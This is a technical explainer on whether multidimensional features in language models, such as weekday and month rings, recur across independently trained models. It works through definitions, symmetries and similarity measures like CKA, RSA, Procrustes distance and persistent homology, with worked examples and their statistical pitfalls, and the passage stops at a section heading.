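# Do multidimensional features recur across independently trained models?

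## What is a multidimensional feature, and when does it count as recurring?

A neural network computes its output in layers. For a given input, the state of the computation at each layer is a list of numbers, called the activation, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token of text (a word or a piece of one) has its own list, a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

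Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is a sum of a few of these directions out of a very large number. For example, an activation that lies far along the "Arabic text" direction probably comes from Arabic text.

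Some features need more than one dimension to represent. Several language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a ring. If separately trained models form the same rings and curves, an account of one model's features helps people understand the next, and a safety monitor that reads activations might need only to be realigned to the new model. If they do not, people have to interpret and monitor each new model from scratch. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering might eventually help anticipate safety problems in models not yet built, which assumes that some of what is learned from one model applies to others.

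### Why one direction is not enough for a weekday

Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a position along one direction, from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6. Sunday and Monday are adjacent in the week but sit at opposite ends of this line, and "two days after Saturday" falls past the end. If the network instead stores $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ for day number $k$, Sunday is close to Monday, but Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. A second number, $\sin(2\pi k/7)$, separates the days in each pair. Together, the two numbers place the seven days evenly around a circle, where adding a given number of days is a rotation by a fixed angle.

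In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found rings of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each ring might just be two ordinary features that happen to occur together, so calling it a single feature requires a definition that rules this out.

### Irreducible features and how to test for them

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps some subset of inputs, those on which the feature is active, to vectors of $d$ numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of these conditions:

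- **Separable:** $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of place names are the paper's example: they appear together, but knowing one says nothing about the other.
- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and one group occupies fewer dimensions than the whole. An encoding of dog breeds with one axis per breed behaves like this, because only one axis is in use at a time.

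A feature is multidimensional in the strict sense if no rotation and shift can reduce it, either to independent coordinates or to a mixture in which some of the inputs lie in fewer dimensions. A continuous ring qualifies. However it is rotated, a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are never independent, and no straight line contains more than a tiny fraction of the points. But if the weekday ring is seven exact points, a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs, so the definition, taken literally, classes the ring as a mixture.

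Real activations are noisy and rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, $S(f)=\min I(a;b)$. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. For two-dimensional features, they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and compute the mutual information from the counts. A low index means that the feature can be split into nearly independent parts.

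For the mixture index they look for the narrow band that catches the largest share of the points:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;P\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $v$ and $c$ set the band's position, and $\epsilon$ (0.1 for the weekdays) sets its relative width. Gradient descent searches over $v$ and $c$. A high share of points inside the band suggests that the feature is a mixture. On synthetic data, the band contained 64% of the points for a feature built to be a mixture and 18% for one that was not.

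Engels and colleagues then scored 1,000 candidate clusters from GPT-2. The weekday, month and year clusters, which they had already identified by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The scores agree well with their earlier picks, but they were unsure whether the other high-scoring clusters are real features that they failed to interpret. They also concede that the definition is purely statistical. It describes how points are spread out, so a cloud of points can pass both tests even if the network doesn't use it.

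Chris Olah suggested another kind of evidence in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days are more naturally described as one continuous feature than as seven features that activate one at a time. Engels and colleagues ran a very similar test on Mistral 7B and found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted along the ring towards the next day. Olah also distinguished two meanings of "linear" that earlier writing had conflated. In the sense that matters for most methods, features add together and a stronger presence means a longer vector. In the other sense, a feature is one-dimensional. A ring can be linear in the first sense without being linear in the second. Each point on the ring then defines a ray, so a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) trained to detect only "Tuesday" will still find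 a direction.

### The manifold inside the subspace

The weekday ring lies in a plane, but most points in that plane, including the ring's centre, correspond to no day. The feature manifold is the set of points that the feature's values occupy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write it as $m(\theta)=\gamma(\theta)V+b$. The matrix $V$ and the offset $b$ fix a flat subspace, and the curve $\gamma$ gives the position of each concept value $\theta$ within it. Two models could both represent weekdays in a plane but have manifolds of different shapes within it.

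Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that "manifold" is partly a convention, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) uses the term differently, for the cloud of activations that a single word produces across different contexts rather than the ring that seven words form together.

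Distances along the manifold may also be meaningful. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two. If the correspondence between concept values and unit-length activation directions is one-to-one and continuous, the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so a cyclic concept gives a loop and an interval gives a curve with two ends.

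Their main theorem adds the assumption that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared concept distance. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is $2-2\cos$, so a small step of size $d$ in the concept becomes a step of about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ on the manifold. A path's length is the sum of its small steps, so every path's length on the manifold is the same constant times its length in the concept. Two models that encode the same concept distances would therefore have manifolds with proportional path lengths, although the manifolds could still bend through space differently.

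Whether two models encode the same distances has to be tested. Modell and colleagues examined the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small and found them almost perfectly in order along a curve (rank correlation above 0.99), with recent years further apart. Distance along the curve was a poor match for the number of years between two dates, but it had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. If a later model also spaced recent years further apart, it would presumably stretch a later run of years, and its curve would match GPT-2's in order but not in spacing. Modell and colleagues also replotted the weekday and month rings of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that they weave up and down, which can't be seen in the usual flat plots.

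### Why raw coordinates cannot settle it

Comparing the 17th entry of one model's activation with the 17th entry of another's is meaningless because the hidden units of a feedforward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, have no fixed order. Swapping two of them together with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the layer's function. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the units in each feedforward layer can be reordered independently of those in other layers.

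The residual stream has even more freedom. For any rotation $Q$, we can replace the stream vector $x$ by $Qx$, each reading matrix $W_{in}$ by $W_{in}Q^\top$ and each writing matrix $W_{out}$ by $QW_{out}$. Every layer then receives the same input as before, since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity and so $W_{in}Q^\top Qx=W_{in}x$. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a whole transformer keeps its outputs under this change if the embedding and the output head are rotated too. The proof assumes RMSNorm, a normalisation step that only divides the vector by its length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026), but *SliceGPT* shows how to fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

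Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated a trained model and found that its loss changed by less than it would with a different random seed. They also found that the axes are not entirely arbitrary after training, since between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard optimiser, which adjusts each coordinate separately.

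Separately trained models do seem to differ by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different seeds. The rotation between any two copies was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. A sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions) trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess did. After one fitted rotation, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. McCann has not tested this on models above 10 billion parameters.

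Models from different developers often represent each token with vectors of different lengths, so no rotation can map one model's space onto the other's. GPT-2 small, for example, uses 768 entries per token, and Mistral 7B uses 4,096. Comparing them requires either looking at relations among the points instead of their coordinates, or fitting a map between the parts of the two spaces that hold the feature.

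### Four grades of match

How much else a comparison ignores decides what "the same feature" means.

| Grade | What has to agree | What may differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topological match | Holes and connections: both are rings, say | All distances, all bends, even the order of the values |
| Linear match | An invertible linear map carries one manifold onto the other, value by value | Stretching and shearing |
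| Shape match | The manifolds coincide, value by value, after shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniform scaling | Position, orientation and overall size |
| Functional match | Both models use the manifold in the same way to produce their outputs | Any geometry for which later layers can compensate |

Once both manifolds are centred, a shape match implies a linear match, and a linear match implies a topological one. Neither converse holds. Suppose model A places winter, spring, summer and autumn on a circle at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and model B stretches the first axis threefold. A linear map connects the two, but no rotation and rescaling does, because winter and summer are as far apart as spring and autumn in A but three times as far apart in B. Now suppose model C keeps A's circle and the order of the seasons but places them at 0°, 30°, 60° and 180°. A and C still match topologically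 because both are circles. But they don't match linearly, because in A the midpoint between winter and summer is also the midpoint between spring and autumn, which every linear map preserves and which isn't true in C.

With only a few values, a test can miss a shared shape or find a match that means little. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) develops one way to measure topology in brains and networks, which links points closer than some threshold and compares the resulting neighbour graphs. In model B, spring and autumn are closer to each other than to winter or summer, so no threshold yields a clean ring, even though the underlying curve is a ring. A linear match can also be guaranteed regardless of what the models learned. Any seven points that span as many dimensions as seven points can will map linearly onto any other seven that do the same,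 so a linear match is informative only when there are more values than are needed to span the subspace.

Functional match is separate from the other three kinds of match. GPT-2 has weekday and month rings, yet it got only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" right, and 10 of 144 on the version with months. Mistral 7B, which also has both rings, got 31 and 125 right, and Engels and colleagues could change its answers by editing the ring. GPT-2 may use its rings for something else, but it does not use them successfully for this task. Two models can also use differently shaped rings for the same purpose, because a later layer can cancel a stretch in the ring by shrinking its reading weights to match (normalisation aside). Equal outputs are limited evidence of a match because, as McCann notes, they can come from quite different internal pathways.

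### Kinds of independence

Models can differ only in random seed, which changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. They can also differ in architecture, data, or developer, and a change of developer normally changes all of these, along with the tokeniser and the training recipe. Agreement across developers is the most useful kind for transferring findings, but the hardest to explain because so many things vary together. A base model and its fine-tuned version are not independent, because the second inherits its weights from the first. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the manifolds of an instruction-tuned model kept their shape but turned into new directions when the model processed its own output. This is evidence about fine-tuning rather than about recurrence across independently trained models.

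There is some evidence of agreement across seeds and architectures. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) shows that separately trained models arrange the same clusters in nearly the same layout. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares Pythia with Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention to carry information through a text. It finds a closely aligned Pythia counterpart for 99.98% of Mamba's sparse autoencoder features. That match rate does not by itself show that the dictionaries would transfer between models, because McCann's seeds matched on 98% of their dictionary directions and their dictionaries still failed to transfer.

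The Mamba comparison suggests that the agreement comes more from the statistics of language than from architecture. If so, models from rival companies are only partly independent, because their training sets draw heavily on the same public web. Finding the same month ring in ten of them may amount to little more than one observation about how people write about months. This hardly matters for predicting what the next model trained on web text will learn, but testing whether the ring is a property of the concept, or of neural networks in general, requires models whose training data really differ.

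## How do you measure whether two models share a shape?

Almost every measure of similarity between models starts by running the same $n$ inputs through both models and stacking each model's activations as the rows of a matrix. This gives an $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$ for the first model and an $n \times p_2$ matrix $Y$ for the second. Row 3 of each might be the average activation for "Wednesday" over many prompts. We then subtract each column's mean, which centres each cloud of points at the origin and so removes any shift. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ are centred.

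*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures into two families. The first compares tables of relations among the inputs, so it doesn't need to match the two models' coordinates. The second fits a map between the two spaces and measures what the map leaves unexplained.

### Comparing tables: RSA and CKA

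Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between inputs in two models. Each model has a list of distances, $D_{ij}=\|x_i-x_j\|$, where $x_i$ is its representation of input $i$. The list has one distance for every pair of inputs, so the seven days of the week give 21. RSA correlates the two lists, usually with Spearman's rank correlation, as in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026).

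Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a cloud of points doesn't change its RSA score, because the first three preserve every distance and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. The rank version is also unaffected by any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. Stretching one axis usually changes the order, which lowers the score. Some researchers replace the straight-line distance with one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that this makes RSA sensitive to rotation.

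Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. The table $K=XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of rows in the first model, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

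Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the linear version, by far the most common. It runs from 0 to 1 and is unchanged by shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but uneven stretching changes it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) popularized it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* by showing that it could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, where the earlier measures they tried failed.

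Published CKA values are not always comparable. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) ran several variants of CKA on the same synthetic data and got different curves, depending on the kind of inner product, the estimator and whether the result was a cosine or an angle.

### Fitting a rotation: Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance belongs to the second family. Rotate or reflect $Y$ until it lies as close to $X$ as possible, and measure the distance that remains:

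$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F$$

The best $Q$ can be computed directly from a singular value decomposition, which writes $Y^\top X$ as $USV^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with reflections), and $S$ holds non-negative numbers called singular values. The solution is $Q=UV^\top$. This matrix is the fitted Procrustes map, and it can convert any vector from one space to the other, including a probe's direction.

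To ignore overall size as well, divide $X$ and $Y$ by their norms first. The result then depends on a single number, the Procrustes cosine:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},\qquad d^2=2-2\cos\theta$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. An angle $\theta$ of 0° means the shapes match exactly, and 90° is the largest possible difference. If the two models have different widths, we can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or use the cosine formula, which gives the same answer.

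The two families agree on which pairs of models match perfectly. Harvey, Larsen and Williams note that two models have identical distance tables exactly when their Procrustes distance, before rescaling, is zero. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the Procrustes error must be small when CKA is close to 1. At lower levels of similarity, the two scores can diverge, because CKA sums the squares of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves.

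### Measures that also ignore stretching

Linear regression allows any linear map $B$ in place of a rotation, and reports the share of one model's variance that the other can predict:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Regression generally gives a different score for predicting $X$ from $Y$ than for predicting $Y$ from $X$, whereas canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is symmetric. CCA finds the pair of directions, one in each space, along which the projections correlate best across the inputs, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations is 1 whenever an invertible linear map connects $X$ and $Y$. CCA and regression therefore test whether the two are linearly related, while CKA and Procrustes distance test whether they have the same shape.

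A similarity measure could reasonably ignore stretches, since the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but argue that scale still carries information, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions and networks trained from different seeds develop similar ones. They also generalize the problem with matching seven points linearly, proving that a score that ignores every invertible linear map is typically the same for all representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. CCA on raw weekday activations would therefore give a perfect score for almost any two models.

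### Seven weekdays, worked through

Suppose model A places day $k$ at $(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7})$, on a circle of radius 1. The squared cosines sum to 3.5 over the seven days, as do the squared sines, and the products of cosine and sine sum to 0. So $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries (3.5, 3.5).

Model B doubles the first coordinate, which turns the circle into an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1. Now $Y^\top Y$ has diagonal entries (14, 3.5) and $X^\top Y$ has (7, 3.5), with zeros elsewhere. The scores follow:

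$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{7^2+3.5^2}{\sqrt{3.5^2+3.5^2}\,\sqrt{14^2+3.5^2}}=\frac{61.25}{71.43}=0.857$$

$$\cos\theta=\frac{7+3.5}{\sqrt{7}\,\sqrt{17.5}}=\frac{10.5}{11.07}=0.949,\qquad \theta\approx 18^\circ$$

Every canonical correlation is 1, because halving the first coordinate turns the ellipse back into the circle.

In model C, the days lie on the same circle as in A, but each day is two places on from the last, so the order around the circle is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Waves that complete different numbers of cycles over the seven days are uncorrelated, so every entry of $X^\top Y$ is 0. CKA, the Procrustes cosine and the canonical correlations are therefore all 0.

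RSA compares the distances between pairs of days, and only three distances occur on the circle. In model A, days that are one, two and three apart are separated by distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. In model C, the same pairs are separated by 1.56, 1.95 and 0.87. The distances therefore rank (1, 2, 3) in model A and (2, 3, 1) in model C, with seven pairs at each rank. Subtracting the mean rank gives (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), whose products add up to −1. Dividing this by 2, the sum of squares of either list, gives a correlation of −0.5.

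| Measure | Circle against ellipse | Circle against two-step circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.79 | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 0.857 | 0 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.949 (18°) | 0 (90°) |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0 |

Models A and C both arrange the weekdays in a perfect ring, but none of these measures reflects that similarity, because they all compare the positions of named days. This is correct for comparing shape but wrong for comparing topology. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. For the ellipse, 0.857 and 0.949 describe the same 2:1 stretch, and neither value shows that the difference is a stretch.

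CKA and RSA disagree about model C because CKA includes the diagonal of the inner-product tables, which holds each point's inner product with itself, and RSA leaves it out. The seven diagonal entries contribute +7 to $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$, and all the others together contribute −7.

### From a score to a true distance

Researchers comparing many models might want to cluster them by similarity. Many clustering methods assume the triangle inequality, where the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Using one minus the cosine as the distance can violate this. If A and B are 20° apart, B and C are 20° apart, and A and C are 40° apart, the distances are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.23, and 0.23 is more than 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. The angles themselves satisfy the inequality, since 20 + 20 = 40.

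Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a general recipe for distances that always obey it. First transform each matrix in some fixed way, for example by centring it. Then choose a set $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations to ignore, and take the smallest distance that they allow:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{G}}\|X-YT\|_F$$

The result is a true distance if $\mathcal{G}$ is a group of isometries, which are transformations that leave distances unchanged. A group contains the transformation that does nothing, the combination of any two of its members, and the inverse of each member. This makes aligning $X$ to $Y$ equivalent to aligning $Y$ to $X$.

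The choice of $\mathcal{G}$ determines how strict the comparison is. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains all rotations and reflections, the recipe gives Procrustes distance. If it contains only reorderings of the units, single units must match one to one. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend this stricter comparison to networks of unequal size and find that single units in deep layers match across networks more closely than chance. Matching single units suits the hidden units of a feedforward layer better than the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary.

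Stretches are not isometries, so they can't go into $\mathcal{G}$. Williams and colleagues handle them in the first step by whitening, which rescales every direction to the same variance. Whitening followed by the best rotation gives an angle whose cosine is the mean canonical correlation. Raising a parameter $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changes the measure smoothly from this version to plain Procrustes.

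They also counted how often an older measure, one minus the mean canonical correlation, breaks the triangle inequality. At $\alpha=1$, where this measure is one minus the Procrustes cosine, 17 of 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain. Among image classifiers with different architectures, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs were. Spearman RSA had 14 violating pairs in the mouse data. These violations matter when building a family tree of 50 models, but not when comparing only two. Taking the arccosine fixes the problem for CKA too, since CKA is itself a cosine.

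### Why seven points agree by accident

Replacing the weekday activations with seven random points in each of two unrelated 4,096-dimensional spaces gives a CKA and a Procrustes cosine close to 1. In so many dimensions, independent random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so all 21 distances between the points are almost the same. Seven equidistant points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of an equilateral triangle, and all regular simplexes with seven points have the same shape. A rotation can therefore align the two sets of points almost exactly.

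Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for the CKA of random data, which for two models of equal width $p$ reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

For $p=4096$ and $n=7$ this is 0.998. A perfect weekday ring scores $\sqrt{2/6}\approx 0.58$ against the same noise, on both CKA and the Procrustes cosine. Correlation-based RSA avoids this problem because it subtracts the average distance, and the remaining deviations are unrelated between the two clouds. Its average over many random pairs is 0, but with only 21 distances, a single pair typically scores about 0.25 above or below 0.

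*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem as overfitting in the case of Procrustes distance. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million free parameters, and seven points can't determine them, so the fitted distance is too small. The paper proves that the error is guaranteed to shrink only with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the error can take four times as many inputs. Its alternative estimator has less of this bias but varies more from sample to sample.

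The same problem occurs with real data. Murphy and colleagues used ordinary CKA to compare image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. The score was high, and it hardly changed when they shuffled the scans so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture.

### What helps, and how far

The simplest remedy is to project each model's points onto a plane before comparing them. In two dimensions, the approximation puts the CKA of seven random points at 0.2. The Procrustes cosine of random points is still about 0.5, so a value of 0.6 in a plane is weak evidence of a shared shape. The plane must be chosen using other data, or it will fit the noise in the points being tested.

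The result also depends on how the plane is fitted. If a researcher uses regression to find the plane in which the days best match a target circle, the fit will almost always succeed because there are only seven points. Nearly any model that distinguishes the days will therefore show a neat ring, even on new prompts, so exposing the problem requires holding out days. Principal component analysis avoids it by picking the directions of highest variance without using a target.

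**Debiased CKA.** This version removes the contribution of the diagonal. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) writes it compactly. Replace each squared norm in the CKA formula with

$$H_{XY}=\|X^\top Y\|_F^2-\frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\|y_i\|^2+\frac{T_XT_Y}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

where $T_X=\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$, and report $H_{XY}/\sqrt{H_{XX}H_{YY}}$. For two regular simplexes with seven points, the three terms are in the ratio 6, −7.2 and 1.2, and they cancel exactly. The two-step circle now gets −0.5, the same as its RSA score, and the ellipse gets 0.84. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices of ever greater width, ordinary CKA climbed while debiased CKA stayed at 0.

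With seven inputs, though, debiased CKA is about as erratic as RSA. For random points, its numerator and denominator are both noisy and close to 0. The correction also doesn't remove all bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. The plain squared distance between the two inner-product tables does have one, though the paper doesn't claim that this distance is better overall. It isn't normalised for scale, and its error still depends on the number of inputs.

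Recording only some of the units introduces a different bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that it makes debiased CKA too low. If two identical representations each have 300 effective dimensions and we sample 200 units from each, their formula predicts a score of 0.40 instead of 1. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, but researchers can avoid it in language models because they can read every unit.

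**Shuffling the labels.** A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the rows of $Y$ while keeping $X$ fixed, and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turns this test into null calibration, which also corrects for the effects of width and depth on whole-model scores. Null calibration sets any score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to 0 and rescales the remaining range so that a perfect match stays at 1.

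Seven days can be ordered in $7!=5{,}040$ ways. A perfect seven-point ring has 14 symmetries (seven rotations, each with or without a reflection), so 14 of those orderings, including the true one, give the same score. The permutation p-value therefore can't go below $14/5040\approx 0.003$, even for two identical rings. That is low enough for a single planned test, but if someone compares all 32 layers of one model with all 32 of another, about three of the 1,024 comparisons could reach this minimum by chance. With four seasons, the minimum is 8/24, or one in three, which is too high for the test to be useful. With twelve months, it is about 5 in 100 million.

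Adding more prompts doesn't lower the floor. A hundred prompts per weekday give 700 rows but still only seven positions, so the shuffle has to move all of a day's rows together. Shuffling the 700 rows separately would produce a tiny p-value for any two models that merely distinguish the days. Even a valid small p-value shows only that the two arrangements agree more than expected by chance. Two models that both separate weekends from working days could pass the test even if neither arranges the days in a ring.

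### Other ways CKA can mislead

CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the points. Davari and colleagues, as summarised by Murphy and colleagues, could raise or lower CKA almost at will by such shifts without changing what the network does. For example, model B might have the same weekday circle as model A, plus a third dimension in which Saturday and Sunday sit ten radii away from the other days. Regression still recovers A's circle from B perfectly, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.49 and the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.67.

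High-variance directions also dominate the score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the squaring of singular values. Suppose two models' weekday rings are as mismatched as A's and C's, but the models also share one direction with ten times the variance of either ring axis. The shared direction contributes a singular value of 35, so CKA is $35^2/(35^2+2\times 3.5^2)=0.98$. The Procrustes cosine is $35/42=0.83$, which is lower but still suggests broad agreement. A high score for a whole layer is therefore almost no evidence about a small ring inside it, so comparing rings requires isolating them first.

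A measure can also make the opposite error and miss a shared shape when one model carries a lot of irrelevant variation. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) takes two copies of the same $k$-dimensional representation and adds strong random noise to one of them in separate dimensions. With $n$ inputs, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, or 0.045 for a ring sampled at 1,000 inputs. The regression score from the noisy copy to the clean one stays at 1, because the regression can give the noisy dimensions zero weight. The score from the clean copy to the noisy one falls to $k/n$.

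They conclude that RSA falls towards 0 as well, but this is false for the formula they use, a plain cosine between tables of squared distances. Strong noise makes all the distances nearly equal, and the cosine between the weekday ring's table and a table of equal distances is 0.88. The conclusion holds for the correlation version, which subtracts the mean.

CKA can also fall below 1 when two models rank the distances between inputs in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that this generally happens when one model's distances are a strictly increasing but nonlinear function of the other's, even though each input has exactly the same nearest neighbours in both. Spearman RSA would be 1 in this case. The lower CKA score is a fault only if the claim that the models share a shape doesn't cover spacing.

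### What a similarity score implies about decodable information

These scores all describe geometry. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) relates them to what a linear readout could extract from each model, which is closer to how representations are used. Suppose each input is assigned a random target number, uncorrelated with the targets of other inputs. For each model, we find the linear readout that best matches the targets, subject to a penalty on large weights. We then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and sum the products. Averaged over all random targets and normalised, this sum is exactly linear CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the output instead of the weights, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation.

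A high CKA means that the same simple readouts tend to work similarly well on both models. But CKA is an average that gives equal weight to every pattern of numbers over the seven days, including many that no later layer would need. If a model uses its weekday ring only to add days, agreement on that task could be much better or worse than the average.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that if the Procrustes distance between two models is small, the average difference between their decoded outputs must be small too. The converse is guaranteed only when the difference between the two inner-product tables is concentrated in a few dimensions. When it is spread over many, each random target reflects only a little of it, so two models can have clearly different shapes and still give similar outputs on average. This makes Procrustes distance the stricter test. Neither score shows that a model uses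 the information, so testing for a functional match still requires editing the activations and watching the output.

### Counting holes

Topological measures don't need matched inputs. The Betti numbers of a shape count its separate pieces ($\beta_0$), independent loops ($\beta_1$) and enclosed cavities ($\beta_2$). *On the effectiveness of persistent homology* (2022) gives (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A line segment has (1, 0, 0), so $\beta_1$ distinguishes a cyclic arrangement of the days from a line.

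A finite set of points has no loops until we decide which points to connect. Persistent homology does this at every scale. At scale $r$, we join any two points no more than $r$ apart and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present. As $r$ grows, loops appear and later fill in. A loop that survives over a long range of scales is probably real, and one that vanishes quickly may be noise. *The Shape of Word Embeddings* (2024) uses these lifetimes to describe clouds of word vectors, and notes that moving the points slightly changes the lifetimes only slightly. *Hidden Holes* (2024) applies the method to the hidden states of language models, one sentence at a time.

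On the seven-point circle, the loop appears at $r=0.87$, when neighbouring days connect, and lasts until $r=1.95$, when every pair is connected. The two-step circle gives the same result because the calculation doesn't use the names of the days. Models A and C therefore match topologically despite their CKA of 0. On the ellipse, the loop lasts from $r=1.70$ to $r=2.44$, a shorter lifetime even though the ellipse is larger. A longer, thinner ellipse would make the loop even harder to distinguish from noise.

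Random points in 4,096 dimensions don't produce a lasting loop, since all the distances are nearly equal and the whole cloud connects and fills in at almost the same scale. For the same reason, strong noise in other dimensions can hide a real ring, so this method also works best after projection onto the right subspace. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their shape metrics don't directly capture topology. Betti numbers, which count holes, do capture topology, but they are the same for a ring of weekdays and a ring of months, so matching Betti numbers don't show which values sit where.

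## Do weekdays and months form a circle in every language model?

The weekday and month rings are the most studied multidimensional features in language models. Researchers have found the weekday ring in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the month ring in at least four of these. None of the studies that found the rings reports a model without them. But five models from three developers is a small sample, and the two Llama models are closely related.

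### Finding the rings

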